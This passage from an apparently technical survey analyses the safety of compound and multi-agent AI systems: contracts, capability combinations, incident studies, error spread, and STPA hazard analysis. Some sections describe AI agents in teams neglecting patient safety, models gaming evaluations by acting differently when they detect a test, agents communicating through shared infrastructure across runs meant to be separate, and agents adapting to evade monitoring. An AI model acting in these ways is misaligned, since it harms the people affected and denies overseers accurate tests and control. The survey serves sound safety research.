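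Language models rarely satisfy a contract every time. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore attach a probability to each guarantee. In their design for an agent such as a care robot, one layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules. Another checks that the surroundings are of a kind for which the developers have certified the robot, and a third controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees hold with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, then

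P(all three hold) ≥ p1 + p2 + p3 − 2

If three guarantees each hold with probability 0.99, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. The chain rule gives the exact probability, but it requires knowing how likely each guarantee is to hold given that the previous ones do.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound that they present as tighter, but it is wrong. It takes the formula above and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs and work on the rest. The formula gives 0.7, and the three pairs add 0.1 each, so the "lower bound" is 1.0. The true probability that all three layers work is 0.9. Adding the pairs produces an upper bound, which can't show that a system is safe enough.

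A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. One hidden instruction in the web page would remove the guarantees for the language model and every component after it. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small violation weakens the guarantee only slightly, but they note that nobody has a suitable way to measure how much two meanings differ. Developers who replace the language model must re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. The design covers only single agents, because its contracts check instructions from a person but not messages from other agents.

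Even formally proved contracts don't combine automatically. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), each step that joins two modules has its own conditions, which someone has to check. If a payment provider later changes its access policy, for example, a developer can use the resulting record of dependencies to trace which contracts relied on the old one.

### Harmless capabilities that combine

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof uses a hypergraph, in which one connection can start from several nodes at once. Each node is a capability, such as searching for flights. Each connection is a rule that applies only when all its preconditions are present, and the capabilities it produces then stay available permanently.

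The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can eventually reach from that set. Spera computes it as follows:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of preconditions.
2. Put the starting capabilities on a list.
3. Take a capability off the list, and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's results to the list, except for any that have already been on it.
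5. Stop when the list is empty.

The algorithm handles each capability only once, so it is fast even for large systems.

Spera's example is a travel agent with 12 capabilities. Once the agent has read the request, it can search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. Comparing prices requires both searches and the user's profile. All the bookings depend on that comparison.

| Starting capabilities | Size of the closure | What it contains |
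|---|---|---|
| reading the request | 4 | the request, the two searches and the visa check |
| the user's profile | 1 | the profile |
| both | 12 | everything, including the bookings |

Seven of the 12 capabilities are out of reach from either starting point alone.

The proof needs only three capabilities (u1, u2 and f) and one rule, that u1 and u2 together produce f. Suppose u1 is reading medical records, u2 is sending email outside the hospital, and f is leaking a record. An agent with only u1 or only u2 can't leak a record, but two agents with one capability each can if they work together. In contract terms, each agent was safe on the unstated assumption that the other capability was absent.

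The theorem is best understood as a clear statement of an old problem in a new setting. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately simple and that researchers in logic and security have long known about similar effects. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that the hypergraph is equivalent to a set of simple if-then rules of a kind database researchers have studied for decades.

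Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. Spera claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method probably doesn't exist. But the closure algorithm can do it quickly by running once on the whole set and once with each capability left out, so a set of ten capabilities needs 11 runs. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take a very long time, because there may be exponentially many.

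The other theorem is that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns, and Spera uses it to justify adding capabilities greedily, one at a time. The three-capability example contradicts the theorem, because when starting from nothing, adding u1 or u2 alone gives one capability, but adding both gives three.

The model also cannot directly represent safeguards. Adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so it cannot make an unsafe set safe. To include a checker that blocks harmful actions, an analyst would have to change the rules.

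Spera examined 900 task runs from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. At least one appeared in 42.6% of the runs (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). A program inferred the dependencies in the ToolBench runs, and two people labelled a tenth of those runs as a check. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks but gives no results for them.

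The figure also counts harmless joint dependencies, such as a price comparison that needs both flights and hotels, so it doesn't measure danger. Spera also has a commercial interest in the approach. The author works at a company called Minerva CQ, and according to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods.

### What an ordinary graph can show

Spera argues that a graph with ordinary arrows can't represent this kind of failure without artificial extra nodes. That is true if an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. In such a graph, if two agents can reach a capability together, at least one of them can reach it alone.

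In a data-flow graph, a node with several parents receives all their outputs together. In the illustrated answer, the checker's factor is p(v | x, z1, z2, z3), so the probability of approval can differ for every combination of images. This factor can describe a checker that approves each smoke-alarm picture separately but blocks the sequence. Similarly, a leak can be a node with the medical record and the outgoing email as parents, which indicates harm only when the email contains the record. An ordinary acyclic graph can therefore represent joint failures if each node has a rule or probability.

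Without those rules, the arrows don't show whether a node needs both parents or only one of them. An analyst who traced only the arrows would still catch the leak. Arrows run from u1 and u2 to f, so the forbidden capability is a descendant of both, and both agents would look dangerous. Unlike the arrows alone, the hypergraph avoids false alarms about agents that have only one of the two capabilities.

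Someone has to discover that the combination is dangerous before either kind of graph can show it, and discovering this usually requires testing the components together.

### Joint failures found by testing

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for updates that are safe separately but unsafe together in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. For example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Because an existing rule lets authorised users access stored accounts, the two updates together give Bob access to the account.

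The team ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They considered only pairs for which the first three runs were safe and each update left the agent able to do its task. For those pairs, they examined what the agent did with both updates. In tests of three updates, every smaller combination had to be safe.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
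| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

No attacker designed these updates. Testing every pair is not enough, since it would have missed all 18 unsafe triples. The rates vary widely with the benchmark, and all the results come from one language model, Qwen3-32B, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

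Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of three kinds of component, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples that mix different kinds. Zhang and colleagues keep a hypergraph of likely interactions and check a combination only when its components are about to contribute to the same action. On AgentDojo, this method ran the safety check on only a third of the actions and missed two of the 22 unsafe pairs, while checking every action missed one.

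A single harmless addition can also make an agent less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without benign "skills", which are reusable instructions for common tasks. Agents with the skills took more unsafe actions, and improving the skills for ordinary tasks could make the problem worse. Researchers have also shown that attackers can deliberately misuse combinations of models that are individually safe.

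### Failures in production

Evidence from systems in use is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents, of which 97 came from public reports on 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components and have a documented cause. It also had to have affected users or alerted the staff on call. Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories:

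| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| retrieval | 38 | an out-of-date search index |
| generation | 31 | false statements based on irrelevant documents |
| tools | 29 | one slow tool that delays the whole system |
| orchestration | 28 | endless retries |
| integration | 24 | data that change format between components |

In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, but the system still used the old model for queries. The search tool kept returning documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Either embedding model would have worked if used for both the index and the queries. The search tool's contract was written on the assumption that the two models matched, but the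 system didn't check whether they did.

In 51% of the incidents, the outputs passed every health check but were wrong. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

The selection rule allowed only systems with several components, so the collection can't show whether compound systems fail more often than single models. It also can't show what share of all failures comes from interactions. Two researchers coded each incident independently, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they calculated this figure after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it overstates how consistently other people would apply the categories.

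At least one reported incident can't have happened quite as described. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality test. But both languages store these two values as the same ordinary floating-point number, so the test should have succeeded.

Paul and Nandy also introduced faults into a test system with six components. Checking the type of all data passed between components cut integration failures by 92%, and quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. Both measures amount to testing a contract's assumption while the system runs. However, the faults were examples of the 23 known failure modes, so the measures would probably catch fewer unforeseen faults.

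### The same model alone and in a team

A component's behaviour can also depend on its role in the system. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why.

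In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which meant an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the cost limit.

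Either a single agent did the whole task, or a team did, with a manager dividing the work among eight coders who couldn't message each other. All nine members of a team ran the same model. In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than single agents.

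| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a team will behave on another. Lower safety scores also generally came with lower costs or more views, so the gaps reflect a different balance between the two goals and not simply worse programming.

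Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it endangered patients, or tried to fix it. A team had nine agents that could have done each, yet with Mythos Preview all three happened less often in teams than with a single agent. Even when agents noticed a problem, they sometimes left it to another agent or argued that it didn't need fixing.

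Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12.4 points to 10.4, so something else must explain most of that gap. The adjustment doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the difference in either task, because the researchers did not assign them at random.

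Having agents review each part of the program did not reliably help, even when their instructions were to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a document stating the system's safety requirements with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. It raised the teams' average score on the sepsis task by 31.8 points, putting them above the single agents, and recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may respond differently.

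These results mean that, in the graph model, a component's role is one of its inputs. The coders ran the same model as the single agent but received different instructions and saw less of the task. If the graph leaves out the instructions, the same factor p(node | parents) seems to describe both cases, although the behaviour differs greatly. Adding the instructions as a parent corrects the formula, but a safety test that the developer ran on the model alone still doesn't show that the coders are safe, because it used different inputs.

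### Adding up risk over ancestors

Some frameworks try to capture the risk of combination by adding points for a component's ancestors. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a score for AI agents at financial institutions. Each agent starts with a score based on its autonomy, its tools and the harm it could do, up to a maximum of 38. The agents form an acyclic graph, and

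composite score = own score + 15 × (number of failed ancestors) + 5 × (number of blocked ancestors)

An agent fails if it does not pass its own behavioural test. The system blocks any other agent that has a failed ancestor.

In a simulation with 17 agents, the failure of one that executes trades blocked its six descendants. One of these formats reports and has a score of only 4.8. It had one failed ancestor and two blocked ones, so its composite score was

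4.8 + 15 + 5 + 5 = 29.8

This is slightly higher than the 29.0 of a working agent that reports on the institution's capital.

Narayanan and Nagaraj set the penalties of 15 and 5 by hand, without data on how often failures spread or how much damage they do. The score therefore can't be read as a probability or an expected loss, whereas the error budget is a sum of measured probabilities.

The score also depends on how finely someone draws the graph. If a developer split one blocked agent into two that run in sequence, every agent downstream would gain another 5 points, although the system would do the same work. Because every failed ancestor counts equally, a connection that absorbs most errors adds as much to the score as one that amplifies them.

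Narayanan and Nagaraj don't use the score to decide whether to block an agent, because three blocked ancestors would then count as much as one failed ancestor. The decision depends only on whether a path leads to the agent from a failed one, so the arbitrary penalties still affect the reported severity but not which agents stop.

A more basic problem is that the score can't detect harm from combinations of safe components. If every agent passes its own test, no agent has a failed or blocked ancestor, so each composite score equals the agent's own score. The two hospital agents that could together leak a record would both pass and add nothing to the risk of any agent downstream. Narayanan and Nagaraj list this situation, in which every agent passes but the system misbehaves, among the gaps in traditional risk management.

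## Loops, memory, run-time changes and connections missing from the graph

The analyses described so far require a graph that has no cycles, stays the same from run to run and includes every connection. Many real systems break at least one of these conditions. An analyst can often repair the graph, but the repaired graph usually needs more nodes or rules out fewer dangers.

### Unrolling a loop

Suppose a language model writes a draft d1 for a request x. A checker then returns a verdict v1, which either approves the draft or lists complaints, and after complaints the model writes a new draft. The arrows from the model to the checker and back form a cycle. Unrolling removes the cycle by giving each pass its own copy of both components. With at most three passes, the factorisation is

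p(d1, v1, d2, v2, d3, v3 | x) = p(d1 | x) × p(v1 | x, d1) × p(d2 | x, d1, v1) × p(v2 | x, d2) × p(d3 | x, d2, v2) × p(v3 | x, d3)

If the checker approves d1, the later copies take the value "not run" with probability one, so the same graph covers runs of one, two or three passes.

Suppose 20% of drafts are bad, and the checker approves 10% of bad drafts and 90% of good ones, independently on each pass. On any pass, the system has a 2% chance of publishing a bad draft, a 72% chance of publishing a good one, and a 26% chance of trying again.

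| Limit on passes | Publishes a bad draft | Publishes a good draft | Publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 2.0% | 72.0% | 26.0% |
| three | 2.7% | 95.6% | 1.8% |
| no limit | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0% |

On average, removing the limit of three drafts hardly changes the risk. But for some requests every draft may be bad, for example because the user has asked for something dangerous. The checker then approves one of the first three drafts 27.1% of the time and one of the first ten 65.1% of the time. With no limit, it eventually approves one, as would any checker that misses bad drafts by chance. If the checker gives the same verdict on every draft of that kind, extra passes make no difference.

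A loop with no limit on its number of passes cannot be unrolled into a finite graph. Narayanan and Nagaraj, who proposed the risk score for financial agents, therefore require the controlling software to enforce a maximum number of passes, T, and to register it in the inventory of agents. Unrolling copies an agent for each pass, so n agents become up to n × T nodes. Their 17 agents with a limit of ten passes would need up to 170 nodes, although in practice only the agents inside a loop need copies.

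The alternative is to leave the system's loop unlimited and stop the analysis after some number of passes. In the example, only 0.12% of ordinary runs continue beyond five passes, but 59% of runs on the dangerous requests do, so an analysis that stopped at five would leave out many of the runs that matter most.

The copies also need careful counting. The error budget has to include the model's deviation on every pass. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score adds 15 points for each failed ancestor, so a failed agent with three copies could add 45 points to every agent after the loop. Unrolling also makes the first draft an ancestor of everything that follows, so the graph can no longer rule out an early mistake affecting any later step.

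### Errors that keep growing

*From Spark to Fire* models how a false claim spreads among agents that repeatedly read each other's messages. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ per round. Each agent j that feeds i and relies on the claim has a probability β of passing it on:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − the product, over all agents j that feed i, of (1 − β × s_j(t))]

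While the claim is rare, products of two probabilities are negligible, and the model becomes approximately linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) lists the probabilities for all the agents and I is the identity matrix. The connection matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent feeds another and a 0 everywhere else. The claim keeps spreading if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in square brackets exceeds 1, which happens when

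βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among A's eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Av = λv for some non-zero vector v.

For any acyclic graph, ρ(A) is zero. The entries of A^k count the paths of k arrows between agents. A path of n arrows among n agents must visit some agent twice, which requires a cycle, so A^n = 0 for an acyclic graph. If λ is an eigenvalue of A with eigenvector v, then λ^n v = A^n v = 0, so λ = 0. If the graph has a cycle, ρ(A) is at least 1. In this model, sustained growth from a small start therefore needs a cycle.

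The number of agents relying on a claim can rise temporarily even in a graph without loops. For example, suppose the first agent in a chain of three starts with a small chance of relying on the claim, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. In the linear model, the expected number of agents relying on it rises to 8.7 times its starting value by round 17, then starts to fall.

The researchers fitted the model to systems of five agents. In 20 trials for each layout, they planted a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it.

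| Layout | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| hub with two-way links to four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| every agent linked to every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

The chain doesn't meet the condition for growth, yet the codeword reached almost all of its agents. With a δ of 0.005, the codeword would take hundreds of rounds to fade, and a system that runs each component once finishes long before that. In another experiment, the researchers planted an outdated notice about a change of data source. It reached 89.2% of the agents in a one-pass chain and all of them in a second chain. Removing cycles prevents endless growth, but components can still repeat errors they receive from earlier ones.

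The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 4 percentage points of the observed averages in these three layouts. However, each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four points to match after its starting value, which made a close fit easier to achieve. The fit also gave all the agents the same starting probability, so it ignored where the codeword entered. In addition, an agent can repeat a codeword without believing anything. The typical error was about 17 points on logs of runs with planted instructions, which are closer to real misuse.

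The condition βρ(A) > δ is a poor guide to how far a claim will spread in a short run. *From Spark to Fire* tested a filter that checked the claims in each message. In a system with a central hub, the filter cut the final spread from 80% of agents to 18% on a light setting and 4% on a strict one. The condition still held at both settings, so it predicted growth even where the claim hardly spread. The paper describes the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

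Where an error starts also matters more than the linear model suggests. When a hub has two-way links to its workers, every agent can reach every other, so you can't distinguish them by listing their descendants. Yet the notice reached all the agents in both systems tested when the researchers planted it at the hub, and only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other when they planted it at a worker. Under the linear approximation, an error at a hub with three workers is only about 1.7 times as potent as one at a worker.

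Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a related theorem about connections of different strengths. In their linear model, a matrix B contains the strength of each connection, and repeated propagation multiplies an initial error by

I + B + B² + B³ + …

The sum converges to (I − B)⁻¹ if ρ(B) is below 1. If B has an eigenvalue equal to 1 or with an absolute value above 1, some errors grow without limit. In an acyclic graph of n components, the sum stops after n terms, so the total is finite however strong the connections are.

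Song and Cai also give an explicit upper bound on the total error, but only when B is "normal", meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose. An acyclic graph's B has only zero eigenvalues, and the only normal matrix with that property is the zero matrix, so the bound never applies to an acyclic graph that has any arrows. Applying it anyway would suggest that errors don't grow, but in a chain of three components whose two connections each double an error, an initial squared error of 1 leads to a total of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.

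### Systems that choose their steps while running

Many agents choose their tools, create helper agents or rewrite their plans as they work. Even when the set of components is fixed, a small difference in one output can change which ones run. An analyst can either draw everything the system has permission to do or rebuild the graph from the record of each run.

A graph of permissions covers every run, as long as something enforces the permissions. Guarantees require this kind of graph, but it is dense. If an agent may call any of ten tools in any order, there are 90 possible connections from one tool's result to a call to another, and many form cycles. A run that calls four tools once each has at most six such connections. In an analysis of all 90, almost any tool would appear able to contaminate any other.

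A graph of permissions can also be out of date. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that agents select tools and delegate work at run time, and that a provider can change the underlying model without the institution's involvement. Their inventory suspends an agent when its model version changes, until the agent passes its tests again. But the arrows in the graph come from the dependencies declared in each agent's configuration file. The inventory flags a declared dependency on an unregistered system but would miss any undeclared dependency.

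A graph rebuilt from a trace has no cycles, because a step can depend only on earlier steps. It also includes helpers that nobody planned. However, it can be built only after the run, too late to prevent harm in that run, and it can't show what might happen in another. If a dangerous combination of tools occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 100 traces has a 37% chance of missing it.

Chowdhury and D'Souza rebuild such a graph for every run in SETA, their method for finding faulty components. Their graphs are trees, in which each node has a single parent, so they can't represent a checker that receives three images together. SETA also compares the steps of an original run with those of a run on an altered input, and the researchers made all runs deterministic so that the steps would line up. This is feasible for image classifiers, but language models can give different outputs even at zero temperature,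 so many of an agent's steps would have no counterpart in the second run.

Developers can combine the two approaches. The software that runs the agent can add each proposed step to the graph, compare the new arrows with the permissions, and block the step if they conflict. Systems that enforce information-flow labels during a run work in roughly this way. Every tool call must then pass through this check, which adds delay. The check also covers only the steps so far, so it may allow a step that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish the task.

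### Memory and shared files

Notes, files and search indexes can outlast the run that created them. If Monday's run stores a false note and Tuesday's run reads it, the note connects the two runs even though their graphs are separate. A note missing from the graph can also be a hidden common cause within a single run, because two components that read it can make the same mistake even though neither passes output to the other.

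Links of this kind can make tests misleading. Suppose a system handles 100 requests a day, and on 1% of days someone stores a bad note that spoils every answer until the next morning. Over the long run, 1% of answers are bad. A developer who tests the system for ten days has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad answers, but if they treat the 1,000 runs as independent, they would expect about ten and almost certainly at least one.

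Hidden common causes also make it harder to predict what an action will do. Song and Cai describe an agent that has often seen a shipment follow a payment update. If some hidden factor triggers both, changing the payment record will not cause a shipment. In an artificial system, they strengthened a hidden factor and tested how well two models predicted the result of an action. The squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3 for a model that had learned only from observed sequences, but stayed at about 0.04 for a model with the correct causal graph.

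Their method for learning the graph treats the agent's own actions as interventions. This is a weakness because, as the same paper explains, hidden factors can influence which actions an agent chooses. Only an action chosen independently of those factors, for example at random, would avoid the problem.

Files that agents both read and write can create a slow feedback loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes one involving a coding agent inside an AI company. The agent's code enters the company's codebase, which the agent then reads as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it may come to share it. No single run contains this loop, so a graph of one run can't show it, even if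 the records are complete.

Modellers can include a memory store that persists between runs by giving it a new node whenever its contents change. Each step that writes to the store has an arrow to the node it creates, and each node has arrows to the steps that read from it. This joins separate runs into one long acyclic graph. It requires a record of every read and write, and an early write can become an ancestor of almost everything that follows. Clearing the store between runs restores their independence, but the system loses the benefit of its memory. Clearing it also does not undo outside effects, such as emails the agent has already sent.

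### Connections that nobody declared

Both repairs depend on knowing that the store exists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in runs meant to be separate communicated through shared infrastructure. A graph of the intended design would have shown no path between those runs.

A single undeclared connection can invalidate the factorisation, the lists of descendants and the placement of checks. The graph doesn't show undeclared connections, so evidence of them has to come from the running system. For example, if two components have no path between them and no common ancestor, their outputs should be independent, so a correlation between them suggests that the graph is missing a connection.

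Developers can also change one component deliberately and look for a response in another. Song and Cai calculate how many trials this takes. Suppose each trial changes the source component with probability at least q, and reveals the response with probability at least r if the change happens. To find all E true connections with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to run

N ≥ log(E/α) / (q × r)

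trials for each connection. The illustrated-answer system has 14 connections. With α = 0.05, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 113 trials for each of them.

The guarantee covers missed connections but not false ones. Song and Cai's rule accepts a connection after a single positive trial. If coincidences produce a positive result in 1% of trials, two unconnected components have a 68% chance of being recorded as connected within 113 trials. Extra arrows are less dangerous than missing ones, but a graph with many of them is of little use. Requiring several positive trials would reduce the false connections but take more trials to find the true ones.

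The formula also requires r to be above zero, so no number of trials will reveal a connection whose effects nobody records. The effects of an undeclared connection are likely to go unrecorded, because developers usually record only the channels they know about.

### What happens inside a component

Even a complete graph describes only which data a component receives and how often it produces each output, not what the component is trying to achieve. A language model that makes random mistakes on 0.1% of requests has the same average deviation as one that deliberately gives harmful answers on 0.1% of requests, so both contribute 0.001 to the error budget. The budget limits how often harm occurs but not how serious it is, and the second model might choose the requests where it can do the most damage.

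Models can also respond to the test itself. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model explicitly reasons about how its training or evaluation works in order to get a higher reward. The model can be wrong about how it is scored. In one evaluation, agents kept working to meet a requirement they believed was scored, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check it.

This is a problem for methods that replay part of a run. Suppose a model follows a malicious message 30% of the time in normal use. In a replay with simulated tools, it identifies the replay as a likely test 80% of the time and then always ignores the message. The replays will show a failure rate of 6%, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the original failure was mostly bad luck. More replays would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 30%.

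Signs that the model is being tested can influence its output, but the graph omits them as a parent of that output. Adding this parent corrects the factorisation, but someone still has to measure how the model behaves when the signs are absent. Replays can use real logs and realistic tools, though a developer can't be certain that the model no longer detects a difference. Monitoring the model in actual use avoids the artificial setting but lets some failures happen.

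### Models that keep the feedback

Some methods represent feedback directly. The table compares two of them with an unrolled (or time-indexed) graph. The last row covers System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering.

| Method | Treatment of a loop | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| time-indexed graph | a copy of each component for every pass | probabilities for a limited number of passes | the graph grows with every pass |
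| state machine | a return to an earlier state | probabilities with or without a limit | the state must include everything that affects the next step |
| STPA | control actions in one direction and feedback in the other | a list of unsafe actions and their possible causes | expert labour, and no probabilities |

Chowdhury and D'Souza define a compound system as a state machine. Each state is a component with a routing function, which selects the next component based on the current one's output. The function can select an earlier component, so the definition allows loops, although their railway system has none.

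A state machine makes the unlimited write-and-check loop easy to analyse. Let p be the probability that the system eventually publishes a bad draft. It publishes one on the first pass with probability 0.02, and with probability 0.26 it returns to the start and faces the same risk again. Therefore

p = 0.02 + 0.26p

which gives p = 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%, without any unrolling.

The calculation assumes that each new attempt is just like the first. But a language model receives its earlier drafts and the checker's feedback, so its next draft depends on the whole conversation. Including the conversation in the state makes the calculation accurate again, but creates far too many states to list. A time-indexed graph can show the growing history. If every pass follows the same rules and depends only on the previous pass, the analyst needs to draw only two neighbouring passes and the arrows between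 them.

STPA comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and engineers use it in fields such as aviation. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
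3. For each action, ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller left it out, got it wrong, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too early or too late.
4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe actions.

The controllers can include people and organisations as well as software. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that even a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to analyse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA needs expert involvement, so engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

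In 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a language-model agent doing research inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues did the same for a coding agent in 2026. Their control structure has a safety team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers, with the company's codebase as the process they control. One unsafe action is the safety team shutting down the agent too late. This could happen even with every component doing its job, if the warning reaches the team late or if the team recognises the danger at once but loses time to the company's approval procedure.

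An ordinary acyclic graph would not show whether a monitor's report arrives in time to affect a decision, because its arrows show order but not time. Carlucci and colleagues note that AI companies describe monitoring their agents after a session has ended. The graph could correctly include an arrow from the monitor to the decision to accept the agent's code, but if the reviewer accepts the code before the monitor's report arrives, the report cannot affect that decision.

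The team also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for ways ordinary variation can cause harm when no control has failed. They identified the company's policies as a common cause, because the same policies set the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. Pressure to work faster could loosen all three, so safeguards that look independent might weaken together. The analysis also showed how a new model could suddenly make the monitoring obsolete, because the company had calibrated the monitoring on the old model.

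Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, so they identified possible hazards without confirming that any occur. They did not rank the hazards because they lacked data on frequency and severity. Other analysts might draw the controls differently and find different hazards. The resonance method assumes that variation comes from people and systems working as well as they can, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid the controls.

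*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a compound system that itself performs safety analyses. Its controllers include a language model, a set of validators, a voting procedure and an engineer. The hazards include a model call that is never logged and a report that is released while validation errors remain. The unlogged call would also be missing from any graph an analyst rebuilt from the trace.

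*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce. The paper's example is an agent that reschedules meetings and emails the people affected. In one case, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent tells a colleague the reason for the change. The analysis leads to a rule about data, which keeps private details out of emails, and a rule about order, which requires an email to every participant after each change.

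Rules derived in this way can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could ban the agent from sending any emails after it has read the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so once it moved the meeting, the ban would forbid the email that the other rule requires.

To look for violations, the team described the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for formal models. Software examined every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. The check applies to the formal model and depends on correct labels for the data. Like an unrolled graph, it covers only a limited number of steps, so it could miss a leak that needs more.
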